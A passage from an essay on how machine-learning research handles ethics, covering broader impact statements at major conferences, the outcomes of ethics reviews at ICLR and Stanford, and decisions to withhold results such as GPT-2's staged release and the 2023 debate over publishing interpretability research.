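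This last argument is reasonable for a small technical improvement, but if everybody in a field makes it, nobody has to deal with the problem. Liu and colleagues recommend that authors say openly which harms are specific to their paper and which are shared by the whole field, and discuss the paper's own harms first.

Only 26 of the 231 statements (11%) proposed a way to reduce the harm, and in five (2%) the authors had put one into practice. One of these five teams was worried about the energy needed to train large models and included an approximation that reduced computation. A weaker proposal came from authors who feared that people could use their algorithm to identify minorities and discriminate against them. They wrote that harmful uses should be prevented, but did not say who should do this or how.

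NeurIPS had asked specifically about negative impacts that year, yet 36% of the statements also discussed positive ones. Only two explicitly claimed that the good would outweigh the bad. Liu and colleagues criticise authors for making this claim without evidence, and for listing benefits and harms without weighing them. Weighing them properly would require estimating how much harm would happen without the paper, which is difficult in a 113-word statement.

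### The rules in 2026

NeurIPS still uses a checklist, and the question on broader impacts again covers both potential positive and negative effects on society. Authors answer "yes", "no" or "N/A" to whether the paper discusses these effects, and add a short justification. If they answer "no" or "N/A", they should explain why.

The guidelines are much fuller than those of 2020. They tell authors to consider what happens if the technology works as intended, if it gives wrong results, or if somebody misuses it. The first case is valuable because authors tend to concentrate on misuse, and a system that works perfectly can still put people out of work. To illustrate a "direct path" to harm, the guidelines explain that people who make generated images more realistic may reasonably mention deepfakes, but people who find a faster general way to train neural networks need not. The guidelines also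 suggest remedies for harms, such as restricting access to a model or monitoring its use.

Two papers illustrate how authors answer, though they may not be typical. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) studied language models that pass data through the same layers several times, in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*. They answered "yes", adding that their own paper's effects were negligible but that this line of research had clear potential for harm, which they discussed in an appendix. They separated the paper from its field, much as Liu and colleagues had advised. Xu, Liu and Sutherland (2026) proposed a better way to run statistical tests on data that arrive over time, in *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing*. They answered "no" and explained that they had briefly mentioned a benefit, discouraging researchers from reanalysing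 data until a result looks significant, but had not addressed any harms.

The second answer is candid, and it is hard to object to for a statistical method with no obvious way to cause harm. But it also shows how little the checklist requires, since authors can comply by reporting that they did not do what the question describes.

ICML has kept the statement as part of the paper, and its 2026 instructions refer authors to a policy on impact statements. In 2025 it told authors whose training data contained copyrighted material to acknowledge and address this in the statement. However, its author template has offered a ready-made statement for papers with nothing particular to report, which says that the work aims to advance machine learning and has many potential consequences, none of which needs highlighting. Readers learn nothing from this statement because it fits almost any paper.

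The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another leading conference, encourages but does not require authors to add an ethics statement of up to one page, which does not count toward the page limit.

### Compulsory and optional statements in AI music research

*Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) examined papers from two conferences and a set of prominent papers on generating music. One of the conferences, the International Society for Music Information Retrieval, gives authors an optional extra page for an ethics statement. Only 37 of its 133 papers in 2024 used it, and the average statement was 169 words long, the same as the NeurIPS average in 2020. Six of the 37 only reported approval by a university ethics board and two others did not discuss any ethical effects of the work, which left 29 papers, or 22% of the total,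 with a real discussion. Copyright was the most common concern, followed by musicians and sound engineers losing work.

The other conference, on new musical interfaces, requires a statement, and 49 of the 50 AI papers that Barnett and colleagues found there had one. Many were one paragraph that followed the wording of the conference's instructions, which ask about funding, conflicts of interest, informed consent and animal welfare. Some authors also explained where their data came from, but few went further. The requirement led nearly everyone to write something, and the instructions largely determined what they wrote. Both effects also appeared at NeurIPS in 2020, when authors copied the sentence the conference offered to theorists.

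Barnett and colleagues also looked at 25 prominent papers on music generation, 20 of which had at least one author from industry. Thirteen contained some form of ethics statement, but only two discussed copyright infringement, compared with 45% of the 29 fuller statements from the first conference. The team behind one system, trained on about 50,000 songs taken from Spotify, used its statement to argue that this was legal. Barnett and colleagues suspect that companies are wary of admitting that infringement is possible. Their evidence is indirect, since the two groups of papers also differ in subject, but Prunkl and colleagues had predicted this kind of omission.

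One of the exceptions was a statement of 1,576 words. In it, the researchers wrote that they were certain models like theirs could plagiarise, and explained that training mostly on Western music had biased their model towards Western rules of composition. Barnett and colleagues recommend that conferences show authors statements like this, make an extra page compulsory and collect the text a week before the paper is due. They think NeurIPS should bring back its separate statement, because a "long and tedious checklist" makes ethics look like bureaucracy and does not reach readers.

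### Ritual, habit and public record

Many researchers suspected from the start that the statements would become a formality. One respondent to Abuhamad and Rheault's survey predicted that this would happen once authors could look up previous years' examples for "inspiration". Another wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels". The short time authors spent, the copied sentences and ICML's ready-made statement all support these critics.

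Writing impact statements as a ritual can also do harm. Liu and colleagues warn that researchers who repeatedly write that the consequences of their work are beyond their control may come to believe it more firmly. Nobody has tested this, but it is plausible, and if it is true, writing such a statement would be worse than writing none.

Defenders reply that even a dull exercise can build a habit. Some survey respondents said that the thinking was the most valuable part, and one approved of the rule because it "forces researchers to reflect on the impact of their research". Interviews by Do and colleagues also support this view. The researchers they interviewed considered consequences mainly when somebody required them to, which suggests that the requirement is useful even when people resent it.

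In 2021, after NeurIPS stopped requiring a section on broader impact, Liu and colleagues could find no discussion of it in about two-thirds of papers, which does not suggest that a habit had formed. The drop shows that authors had written most of the statements because of the rule. But authors had little warning or guidance in 2020, as Ashurst and colleagues point out, and one year is a very short time in which to change a profession, so the drop does not show what authors would have done after five or ten years of the rule.

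The argument from the public record is stronger because it does not depend on anyone's state of mind. The 2020 statements publicly collected the views of almost 1,900 teams, so anyone could see that authors often thought of privacy and bias and seldom of jobs. A funder could use this to decide which risks need more study. A record also makes it harder for researchers to claim later that nobody could have foreseen a particular misuse. Nanayakkara and colleagues borrow the philosopher Heather Douglas's distinction between negligence, which is failing to foresee an unreasonable risk, and recklessness, which is foreseeing the risk and going ahead anyway. A published statement gives outsiders some evidence of whether researchers were negligent, reckless or neither.

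By this standard, the move to a checklist made things worse. Liu and colleagues needed a purpose-built program to find discussions that had all been under one heading the year before. The record also depends on authors' willingness to write down awkward facts, and the papers on music generation suggest that they won't when an employer might face a lawsuit. A separate section with specific questions, such as ICML's on copyright, would make such gaps easier to notice.

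A broader impact statement would do little to change the project it describes. Nanayakkara and colleagues concluded that most authors in 2020 had written theirs near the end of the work, partly because NeurIPS announced the rule when many projects were already well advanced. The health-planning team, for example, could warn about automated calls, but it had already built the algorithm.

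## Ethics review at ICLR and at Stanford: after the work is done and before it is funded

Unlike an impact statement, an ethics review gives reviewers a chance to ask for changes to the project itself, but how much they achieve may depend on when the review takes place. Reviewers at ICLR and other conferences see a paper after the researchers have collected the data and run most of the experiments. At Stanford University, a panel reviews some AI projects before the researchers receive their grant, when most of them can still change the design.

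### How authors and reviewers argued at NeurIPS in 2021

Both reviews had a forerunner at NeurIPS, which in 2021 expanded its small ethics review pilot from the year before. Ordinary reviewers could tick a box to flag a paper and choose a category such as privacy or harmful applications. Two ethics reviewers from a pool of 105 people from many disciplines then joined the discussion of the paper. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) describes the reviews as "educational, not prohibitive".

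Reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions, about 3%. NeurIPS made its acceptance of eight papers conditional on specific changes, and all eight eventually got in. It rejected one paper on ethical grounds because the authors could not realistically have fixed the problem before the final version was due.

Liu and colleagues read the 96 public ethics reviews, which covered 50 papers. The reviews of 215 rejected papers stayed private, so the sample consists mostly of accepted papers. In two-thirds of the reviews, the reviewer advised authors to add something to the paper, and in only 6% to remove something. About half contained advice to identify or discuss a problem more fully, and 27% contained advice on reducing the harm. One reviewer asked a team to drop its experiments on predicting how attractive people are. Another objected to a team's use of Tiny Images, a dataset that its creators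 had withdrawn. The team agreed to replace it and explained that it had used the dataset only because an earlier paper had.

Authors replied to 56 of the 96 reviews, and in every reply they were open to at least some of the advice. Many also defended their work, pointing to its benefits in 15 replies and narrowing its intended use in 12. One team, for example, hoped other researchers would use its model but did not want anyone to put it into a product.

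Ethics reviewers sometimes excused authors by arguing that a problem belonged to the whole field. Authors had made the same argument in their impact statements. One reviewer thought that a single team should not be held responsible for using two well-established but ethically questionable image datasets. Another was less forgiving when authors admitted that their method needed a lot of data and added, in effect, that every other method did too.

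The friendly replies are weak evidence that anything changed. The authors were still hoping for acceptance when they wrote them, and NeurIPS checked only conditionally accepted papers to see whether the authors had followed the advice.

Bengio and colleagues also found that flags depended heavily on who reviewed a paper. As part of a wider experiment, NeurIPS sent 882 papers to two separate committees. One committee flagged 23 of them and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Chance would have produced about 0.6 shared flags, so the flags were not random, but a second committee repeated a flag only about one time in seven. When two ethics reviewers read the same paper, both found no ethical issue in about 35% of cases, and they disagreed in another 26%. Late in the process, the organisers searched for keywords and found papers on surveillance and face generation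 that nobody had flagged.

The next year's organisers had similar trouble. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reports that reviewers gave no category for 115 of the 419 papers they flagged in the main track. The organisers read all 115 and found no apparent ethical issue in 103. In 2023 reviewers in the main track had to name a category. NeurIPS (2023) reported that the share of papers flagged fell from 4.4% to 3.8%, and its ethics chairs took this as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. It could equally mean that reviewers had become more careful about flagging papers, or less watchful.

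### What authors changed after a flag at ICLR

ICLR publishes all its submissions and reviews, even for rejected papers, so outsiders can check what authors did after the discussion ended. Nishi and colleagues collected 47,893 submissions from 2021 to 2026, along with about 185,000 reviews, and found ethics flags on 2,498 of the papers. Flags rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. Of the flagged papers, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn.

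Nishi and colleagues then had to find later versions of those papers. Authors often change a paper's title, scope or list of coauthors before they submit it elsewhere, so searching for the old title is not enough. The researchers searched a public index of research for similar titles, surnames and terms, and found 6,618 candidates. They kept the 601 best matches, read each pair of papers and confirmed 446 as resubmissions.

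For each pair, they found the reviewer's concern, compared the relevant parts of the two versions and assigned the paper to one of five categories. They counted data, models, evaluations and experimental design as methods. Procedures included consent, oversight and decisions about who could access data or a model.

| What changed in relation to the concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing observable | 217 | 49% |
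| Mainly the wording | 153 | 34% |
| Procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods | 5 | 1% |

In 370 of the 446 papers (83%), the authors either changed nothing in response to the concern or changed only the text, for example by adding a limitation or toning down a claim. In the other 76 (17%), they changed the research itself. Some removed identifying details from their data or restricted access to it. Others added consent procedures or safety evaluations, or sent the project to an ethics board.

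Better wording can still be useful. A hospital that reads a clear account of a model's limits is less likely to use the model on the wrong patients. But if the reviewer objected that people had never agreed to the use of their data, adding a paragraph about limitations doesn't help them.

### Why concessions disappear after a rejection

To find out why so little changed, Nishi and colleagues read the complete review histories of 25 papers, chosen to cover a range of outcomes. In 11 the research seemed to have changed, in eight it had not, and in six the authors had already been following the practice in question. Authors often answered ethical criticism at length and conceded some of it, then left the concessions out of the next version.

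Nishi and colleagues attribute this to incentives. While the discussion is open, reviewers can raise a paper's score, which gives authors a reason to agree with them. After a rejection, those reviewers no longer have influence, and the next conference appoints new ones who may never hear of the concern. The duplicate reviews at NeurIPS support this explanation. If a second committee repeats a flag only one time in seven, an author who ignores the first flag will usually not be flagged again.

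Ethical concerns also seem to have carried little weight in the reviews. In most of the 25 cases, only one of the three to five reviewers raised the concern, and the others wrote about technical matters. In at least one case, the reviewer who stressed ethics gave the paper a 6, while reviewers who had not flagged it gave it a 4 or 5. Those authors had more to gain from running another experiment than from addressing the ethical problem. Several teams never accepted the criticism and treated it as a dispute about the conventions of their discipline.

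Nishi and colleagues also invited 25 researchers to an interview, but only three responded. One described the resubmitted papers as "mostly similar" to the originals, with more tables and metrics, and said that reviews were "mostly to filter out papers". Another had rewritten the introduction and abstract, left the methods and results essentially unchanged, and compared peer review to a "coin flip". The third complained that computer scientists had focused on one aspect of the paper and missed the larger picture. That team cut the disputed material, rewrote the introduction and recruited 5,000 people for another round of annotation, which the researcher called "an editorial process". It is unclear whether the ethics flag influenced these changes.

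These interviews suggest that some authors see review mainly as a test of presentation. They don't establish that anyone conceded a point just to get a better score. An author might instead have agreed in haste and later decided the reviewer was wrong, or forgotten the point in the months before the next deadline.

### How much the 83% shows

Nishi and colleagues acknowledge that they could not count projects that authors abandoned because of a flag, which would be the largest change. They found no resubmission for 1,411 of the 1,857 rejected or withdrawn papers. Flags would have changed as many projects as they left unchanged only if authors had abandoned 294 of those 1,411, about a fifth, on ethical grounds. That seems unlikely, since most reviewers in the cases Nishi and colleagues read had technical objections, and a paper can go untraced because its authors gave up on publishing it or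 changed it beyond recognition.

The study also leaves out the 641 flagged papers that were neither rejected nor withdrawn. Reviewers have the most influence over papers that are close to acceptance. In its account of the 2023 ethics review, ICLR reports that it accepted five papers only on condition that their authors address the ethics committee's concerns. The 17% does not include changes made to meet such conditions.

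ICLR's account also shows that a flag did not always lead to an expert review. In 2023 the conference's chairs went through 190 flagged papers, and the ethics committee discussed at least 20 in detail. The committee gave priority to papers with an average score above 4.5 out of 10, so many authors whose papers were rejected probably heard about the ethical problem only from the reviewer who flagged it. For them, the study measures the effect of one reviewer's objection, a weaker intervention than a full ethics review.

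Some authors were also right to change nothing, because the flag on their paper was a mistake. If about 35% of ICLR's flags were groundless, as the NeurIPS figures for 2021 would suggest, roughly 290 of the 446 papers had a real problem. Even if all 76 changes were to those 290 papers, only 26% of the authors with a real problem changed their research.

The flags may not have caused all 76 changes. Authors revise their methods for many reasons between one conference and the next, and Nishi and colleagues did not compare the flagged papers with similar ones that had no flag. Authors may also resist changing their methods after technical criticism, so it would help to know how often they do. The percentage could differ at NeurIPS or ICML, although authors there go through much the same cycle of review, reply and decision. The finding that most authors did not change their research looks fairly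 secure.

Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors who resubmit a paper confidentially disclose earlier flags and say whether they changed the research or disputed the concern. An independent ethics reviewer could then reassess the problem, while the ordinary reviewers would not see the earlier review. This would make it harder for authors to drop changes they had promised. But authors would also have to keep answering mistaken flags, so conferences would first need to flag papers more accurately. Their other main proposal is an ethics review before the full paper, while authors can still change how they collect data or design experiments.

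### How Stanford reviews a project before funding it

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review takes place earlier still. It covers possible harm to society, and researchers have a strong reason to take part because they do not receive their grant until the review is over. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the review's first year, when it covered AI projects for the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI).

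Applicants submit a statement, usually about a page long, with their proposal. They describe the most important risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They must then set out principles that researchers in their field should follow to reduce these risks, and explain how their own design applies those principles. The organisers added this second part because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

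HAI first judges the proposals on merit and sends the panel only the ones it wants to fund. At least two professors on the panel read each proposal, one from a field close to the project and one with a different perspective. The panel has included philosophers, anthropologists, computer scientists and medical faculty. Each reader writes comments and scores the project from 1 (no concern) to 5 (very concerned). Applicants do not see the scores. The panel then meets to discuss the most worrying proposals and decides which applicants must reply. The chairs and those applicants discuss the problems by email or in person until they agree on a plan. The panel can recommend against funding as a last resort, but HAI makes the final decision.

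One team wanted to build AI tutors and test them in schools. The panel asked whether schools might use the tutors to replace teachers, and which students would be represented in the data. It also warned that a tutor trained to keep students engaged for as long as possible might learn to concentrate on those who were likely to stay anyway and neglect poorer students, who drop out more often. The panel approved the project after the researchers committed to designing the system for a classroom with a teacher present, testing it with diverse groups of students and working with experts on educational equity.

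The panel settled for much less from a team developing a sensor to measure stress at work. The applicants recognised that employers or repressive governments could use it for surveillance, but promised only to take privacy seriously. When the panel asked for specific design features, the applicants explained how they would protect their data, but said little about what would happen once a company sold the technology. In the end they promised that every paper from the project would explain the privacy features and why they mattered. Nishi and colleagues would probably have classed this promise as a change of wording.

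A third team was building models to interpret satellite and other remote images for environmental research. The team argued that its work would add little risk because authoritarian governments already had the resources to train such models for surveillance. The panel noticed that this argument about counterfactual impact assumed such governments would find other datasets more attractive than the team's own. It suggested gathering data on how people in each region were already under surveillance, but did not require a reply.

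### What changed in the first year and after five

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for smaller seed grants. It asked the applicants for all six large grants and ten of the seed grants to respond to its comments, and eventually supported all 41 proposals. On 26 of the 35 seed proposals, the panel raised a problem that the applicants had not mentioned. Applicants most often wrote about unrepresentative data, while the panel most often added possible harm to particular groups, such as people too poor to use a new tool.

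Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers on the 35 seed projects, and 23 responded. All were willing to go through the review again, and 58% said it had influenced the design of their project. Among those who had to respond to the panel, 67% said so. The sample was small, and *Ethics and society review*, the journal version of the study, gives a 95% confidence interval of 37 to 77% for the 58% figure.

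Interviews with 16 researchers help clarify what "influenced" meant. Four named something specific they had changed. One of them, who was studying well-being in buildings, was considering turning the whole project into a study of how to protect privacy, with buildings as one application. Another changed how the team worked with local experts. Six more had barely started and expected the review to affect their decisions later. Five said the review had changed nothing, and one said it could have changed something if the team had not already collected its data.

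Researchers also said writing for a panel made them think harder. One engineer's team spent two hours thinking up bad uses for its technology because it did not want to look foolish in front of the professors. But many researchers wanted more help. The panel suggested specific ways to reduce a risk for only six of the 35 seed projects, and some researchers could not tell whether the panel considered the problems it raised serious. Another engineer, who had replied to the panel more than once, said the last round felt like "busy work" because the questions were never going to change the design.

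Most interviewees thought the panel should be able to reject an especially harmful proposal, though several said only after researchers had refused to cooperate. Engineers were more doubtful. One argued that somebody would do the worrying research anyway, so it was better to study the dangers than to block the project. A medical researcher asked why the panel should have so much authority when, unlike a human-subjects review board, it would face no consequences if a project it approved went wrong.

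In response to worries about academic freedom, Bernstein and colleagues say that researchers can always seek funding elsewhere. That is true while only a few funders require such a review, but it also lets the people with the most to hide avoid it. If every funder required the review, nobody could avoid it, and the response would no longer hold. They recognise this and suggest publishing clear principles for the panel's decisions.

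By November 2024 the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals, involving over 250 researchers and $67 million. In a letter to the US National Science Foundation, Stanford HAI (2024) listed the most common risks in the projects it had reviewed. Bias came up in 80% of projects, deliberate misuse in 61%, worsening inequality in 60% and loss of privacy in 45%. The list does not include loss of human control over AI or the possibility that a project might speed up dangerous capabilities. The review has dealt mostly with harms to society from particular applications, and less with the safety questions that worry researchers such as Hendrycks and Mazeika.

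The organisers had concluded that asking how people would use a technology in a particular setting was more useful than asking whether it was dangerous in general. For example, they worried that insurers might use a tool for diagnosing cancer to refuse claims. They had also replaced the first year's open-ended prompt with a template of specific questions, such as what could go wrong if the tool malfunctioned, because applicants without training in ethics needed somewhere to start. They still thought the review had to be compulsory, since a voluntary one would attract only researchers who already cared.

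Their best example of a lasting effect began with an algorithm for predicting whether new chemicals are toxic. While filling in the statement, the researchers realised that someone could use it to design poisons. They promised to publicise the algorithm's proper uses and monitor how people used it, but the panel wanted more. The researchers consulted government officials, companies and other scientists, and found the existing guidance inadequate. They went back to the panel, which began developing its own guidance on the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

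The review's organisers helped write the letter, which contains no new figures on how many projects changed. The writers acknowledged that the main burden of the review is the time it takes from expert reviewers. They suggested that a large funder could add one or two people to its existing panels instead of creating a separate process. In the first year, Bernstein and colleagues had estimated that staff could screen out about half the proposals before professors saw them. Stanford HAI has kept the review, and its *2026 Seed Grants* lists the panel's recommendations among the criteria for choosing projects.

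### Whether earlier review works better

Stanford's 58% and ICLR's 17% measure different things. Nishi and colleagues compared two versions of a paper to get the ICLR figure, while Bernstein and colleagues asked Stanford researchers whether the review had influenced them, which is a much easier test to pass. The closest equivalent at Stanford is the four of 16 interviewees (25%) who could name a specific change. With so few people, the difference between 17% and 25% is very weak evidence that early review works better.

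The two groups of researchers also differed. Every paper in the ICLR study had been flagged, whereas ten of the 15 Stanford projects in the interviews had passed without revision, so there was often less to change at Stanford. That makes Stanford's 25% more impressive. But Bernstein and colleagues note that a few researchers had applied to the programme because it included an ethics review, and these researchers may have been planning to make changes anyway.

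The two reviews also differ in how much power the reviewers have. Stanford's panel can hold up a grant until it gets an answer, but ICLR's reviewers lose their influence when they reject a paper. The eight papers that NeurIPS accepted conditionally in 2021 help separate the effect of this power from the effect of timing. Their reviews came late, but the organisers could still withhold publication, and all eight teams met their conditions. These papers probably had fixable problems, so the example shows only that late review can work when reviewers keep some power over the result.

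Some problems need an early review. NeurIPS rejected one paper on ethical grounds in 2021 because it was too late for the authors to fix the problem, and it was much the same for the Stanford team that had already collected its data. Early reviewers face the other half of the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology's effects are hard to predict early on, and researchers may also change their plans once they have the money. Bernstein and colleagues therefore wanted grant holders to report each year on whether their project had changed in ways that needed another discussion.

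Such reports would also allow a fairer comparison. Someone could list what each Stanford team promised, read the papers it later published, and sort the results into the five categories that Nishi and colleagues used.

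## When to withhold a result: GPT-2, interpretability and cryptography

People who write impact statements and ethics reviews usually assume that the work will be published. But researchers occasionally withhold all or part of a finished result because they think publishing it would do more harm than good. OpenAI did this in 2019 with its language model GPT-2. In 2023 some safety researchers proposed doing it with discoveries about how neural networks work. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic did it with weaknesses they had found in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private online.

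### OpenAI releases GPT-2 in four stages

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the internet, and the model could write coherent paragraphs. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* that it would not release the trained model because it was concerned about malicious uses. It released a much smaller version instead and described this as "an experiment in responsible disclosure".

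OpenAI published a paper about GPT-2, so it mainly withheld the weights, the numbers that a network learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the skill or money to train one. According to *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020), OpenAI worried that people would mass-produce human-looking text, such as fake product reviews, fake comments on news articles and fake news.

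The first version had 124 million parameters (roughly, weights). OpenAI's *GPT-2* follow-up (2019) describes the next two stages, a 355-million-parameter model in May and a 774-million-parameter model in August. The full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, came out on 5 November. MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI adopted this "staged release" only in May, having at first simply withheld the full version. While it withheld the full model, OpenAI worked with selected research institutions to study what the model could do. The stages gave OpenAI a chance to stop if something went wrong, and in August it said that misuse of the 774-million-parameter version, or a worrying finding from a partner, could still change its plan.

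According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, a summary of OpenAI's August report, the partners found that GPT-2's output could be as credible as New York Times articles and was very difficult to detect. But OpenAI had found no malicious uses of the versions it had released. In November it still had no strong evidence of misuse. It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords), but had found no code, instructions or actual cases. It acknowledged that it could not know about every threat. It also found that larger models' text was harder to identify as machine-made, although detectors improved when researchers trained them on that text.

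Many academics thought the precautions were unnecessary. A day after the announcement, Howard (2019) wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that language researchers had reacted mostly negatively, saying that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI was only seeking media attention. Others said that withholding the model was futile. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that a malicious group could easily do the same, and by August OpenAI knew of five groups that had replicated the full model.

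These two objections do not fit together very well. The students' ability to copy GPT-2 mattered only if the model was dangerous, and in that case they made things worse by publishing their copy. OpenAI also had defenders. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, published in The Gradient, answered a common comparison with Photoshop by pointing out that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

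By November other developers had released models larger than GPT-2. OpenAI's final *GPT-2* announcement (2019) says the company finished its staged release anyway, to give developers of more powerful models a complete example to learn from.

Later events support the critics' view of GPT-2 itself more than OpenAI's. Nobody seems to have done much harm with the 774-million-parameter version, which was half the size of the full model. But OpenAI also predicted, correctly, that misuse would become more likely as generated text became more reliable and coherent. In 2024 it reported that several covert propaganda campaigns had used its newer models, though without gaining much of an audience.

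### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe, two researchers at Oxford, noticed that both sides in this dispute had borrowed their arguments from computer security. Someone who finds a flaw in a program normally warns the company that makes it and publishes the details later. OpenAI took the phrase "responsible disclosure" from this practice. One of the Brown students cited the same practice to argue against OpenAI, pointing out that security researchers often wait only about a month before publishing.

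Publishing software flaws tends to improve security because programmers can often patch them within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely, and most users receive it automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether AI research has these advantages too. Their answer depends mainly on who else would find the result, who can use it and how fast a fix spreads.

Publishing a result makes little difference to attackers or defenders who would have discovered it themselves or learned it from others on their side. In AI, the defenders are often large companies such as Facebook, which employ many AI researchers and may already know a paper's findings. A small group of criminals is less likely to know them, so it has more to gain from publication.

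Researchers often say that another team will soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should disregard this when deciding whether to publish, and ask what they would want the whole field to do. Suppose five teams have the same dangerous result. If each one publishes because the other four probably will, the result comes out even if all five would have preferred to withhold it.

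This seems to conflict with judging research by its counterfactual impact, since a team that withholds a result prevents nothing if four others publish it. A team does have to take the others into account when it estimates the effect of withholding, but a rule for the whole field can't work if every team may publish on the grounds that others will. Withholding a result makes most sense when it encourages other teams to do the same. OpenAI's decision may have had this effect to some degree, because some of the groups that replicated GPT-2 also released their models in stages.

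Attackers can use a result only if they come across it, understand it and have whatever else they need to apply it. Publication therefore gives the most help to people who are skilled enough to apply a result but could not have discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone". A new idea is most useful to experts, code helps people who could not have written it from the paper, and weights help those who can't afford to train a model. On this account, OpenAI's decision to publish the paper and hold back the weights was reasonable. It made things harder for spammers who could only download a model, though it did not stop the five groups that could train their own.

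Some flaws take far longer to fix than others. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete fix was to replace every master-keyed lock system with one that had no master key. Locksmiths accused the researcher of being irresponsible.

Many misuses of AI are even harder to fix because they exploit ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The attack worked because people recognise each other by voice, and a software patch can't change that. Software that detects artificial voices might help, but someone would have to monitor calls, and it would sometimes flag real voices as artificial.

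A detector can also help attackers. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, so that researchers could study the threat and learn to detect it. When the team used its detector to filter Grover's articles, those that got through were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them. A forger with access to the detector could filter articles in the same way.

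Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They do not estimate the fraction. They also leave out the other benefits of open science, such as faster progress and outside scrutiny of laboratories, so a result that helps attackers more than defenders may still be worth publishing.

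GPT-2 also raises the question of how much attackers want the result. Many people could have used the model and there was no good defence against it, yet little harm seems to have followed. It may not have written well enough for attackers to bother with it when they could write spam themselves.

### Interpretability and "Hungry Hungry Hippos"

The 2023 dispute was about mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its outputs. Safety researchers hope to use it to check, for example, whether a model is deceiving its users. They worried that AI companies would use their papers to build more capable systems before anyone knew how to make those systems safe. They were less worried about criminals reading the papers.

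Their main example was *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, a December 2022 paper by Fu, Dao and colleagues. Most language models are transformers, which compare each word with the words before it. This works well but takes a lot of computation on long texts. State space models need less because they read a text in order and keep only a summary of fixed size, but they were worse at language. Fu and colleagues wanted to know why.

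Fu and colleagues tested state space models on small artificial tasks, including one taken from interpretability research. Researchers at Anthropic had found parts of transformers, called induction heads, that look for an earlier appearance of the current word and copy whatever came after it. For example, if "Captain Okonkwo" has appeared once in a story, an induction head helps the model write "Okonkwo" the next time it reaches "Captain". State space models were bad at tasks like this. Fu and colleagues designed a component, H3, that could recall earlier words and compare them. A small model that combined H3 with only two attention layers, the parts of a transformer that compare words, predicted text slightly better than an ordinary transformer of the same size.

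Interpretability clearly influenced this work, but it is harder to say how much difference it made. Another of the tasks, associative recall, came from older research on memory in neural networks and reveals almost the same weakness, so Fu and colleagues might have found the problem without Anthropic's discovery, perhaps a little later.

Some people who admired Anthropic's work thought that publishing it had probably done harm. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, made a more general case for secrecy in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*. Soares supported interpretability and considered it some of the best safety work that large numbers of people could do. But researchers would have to understand AI systems far better to make a real difference to safety, and Soares expected them to come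 across serious improvements in capabilities first. They would then need to work in private. Soares suggested a network of researchers from different organisations who would share findings freely with one another and promise not to use them to advance capabilities.

Soares conceded that the field did not seem close to any dangerous insight in 2023 and that secrecy would slow its growth. Soares also thought it much more important to stop people from publishing research directly about capabilities. In the essay, Soares mainly wanted to establish that there was a trade-off, and left researchers to weigh the costs and benefits themselves.

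In April 2023 two safety researchers, after asking colleagues for their opinions, proposed deciding case by case whether to publish. They thought no general answer was possible, and that the decision should depend on how easily a paper would help people make AI safer compared with how easily it would help them make it more capable. Under their proposal, researchers would first show work that could greatly advance capabilities to a few trusted people and organisations, and would publish the rest widely. The two also warned that a good record with minor papers should not reassure anyone, because a few important papers would probably account for most of the effect.

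These criteria are sensible but hard to apply. The same two researchers thought that better interpretability tools would probably be more useful for both purposes, so the papers most worth sharing would also be the most worrying. For example, the discovery of induction heads gave other interpretability researchers something to build on, but its discoverers could hardly have known that a team working on state space models would turn it into a test.

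Many researchers replied that interpretability's effect on capabilities had been tiny. One reader of Soares's essay knew of only two papers in which interpretability had led to better language models, both from the same laboratory. The reader thought that, apart from larger scale, most advances had come from trying changes to a model's design and keeping those that worked. But the reader also mentioned an argument that developers might start looking to interpretability for ideas, because trial and error becomes more expensive as models grow.

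Others argued that secrecy would do more harm than Soares acknowledged. Software improves when thousands of people use it, complain about it and fix small faults, and one reader expected the same of interpretability tools. This reader would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if everyone could then look inside their own models. Another pointed out that the researchers who held back would be the cautious ones, so the fastest progress might come from teams that thought safety would work out without special effort.

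Some interpretability researchers thought that if a result would be too dangerous to publish, it would usually be better to work on something else from the start. This advice is useful when researchers can guess what they will find, but as the Collingridge dilemma suggests, they often can't. The same researchers noted that some methods for making models easier to understand also make them slightly worse at their tasks, and that publishing those methods carries little risk.

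In 2023 Gu and Dao based part of the design of Mamba, a better state space model, on H3, and again used an induction task to test it. Nvidia and IBM have since released language models that combine Mamba and transformer components, mainly to process long texts more efficiently. So the critics of publication were right that the line of work begun in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* would reach commercial products. But interpretability had contributed a useful test, while the mathematics and engineering came from research already under way. Its effect on the overall pace of AI was probably much smaller than that of RLHF, which safety researchers were also arguing about at the time.

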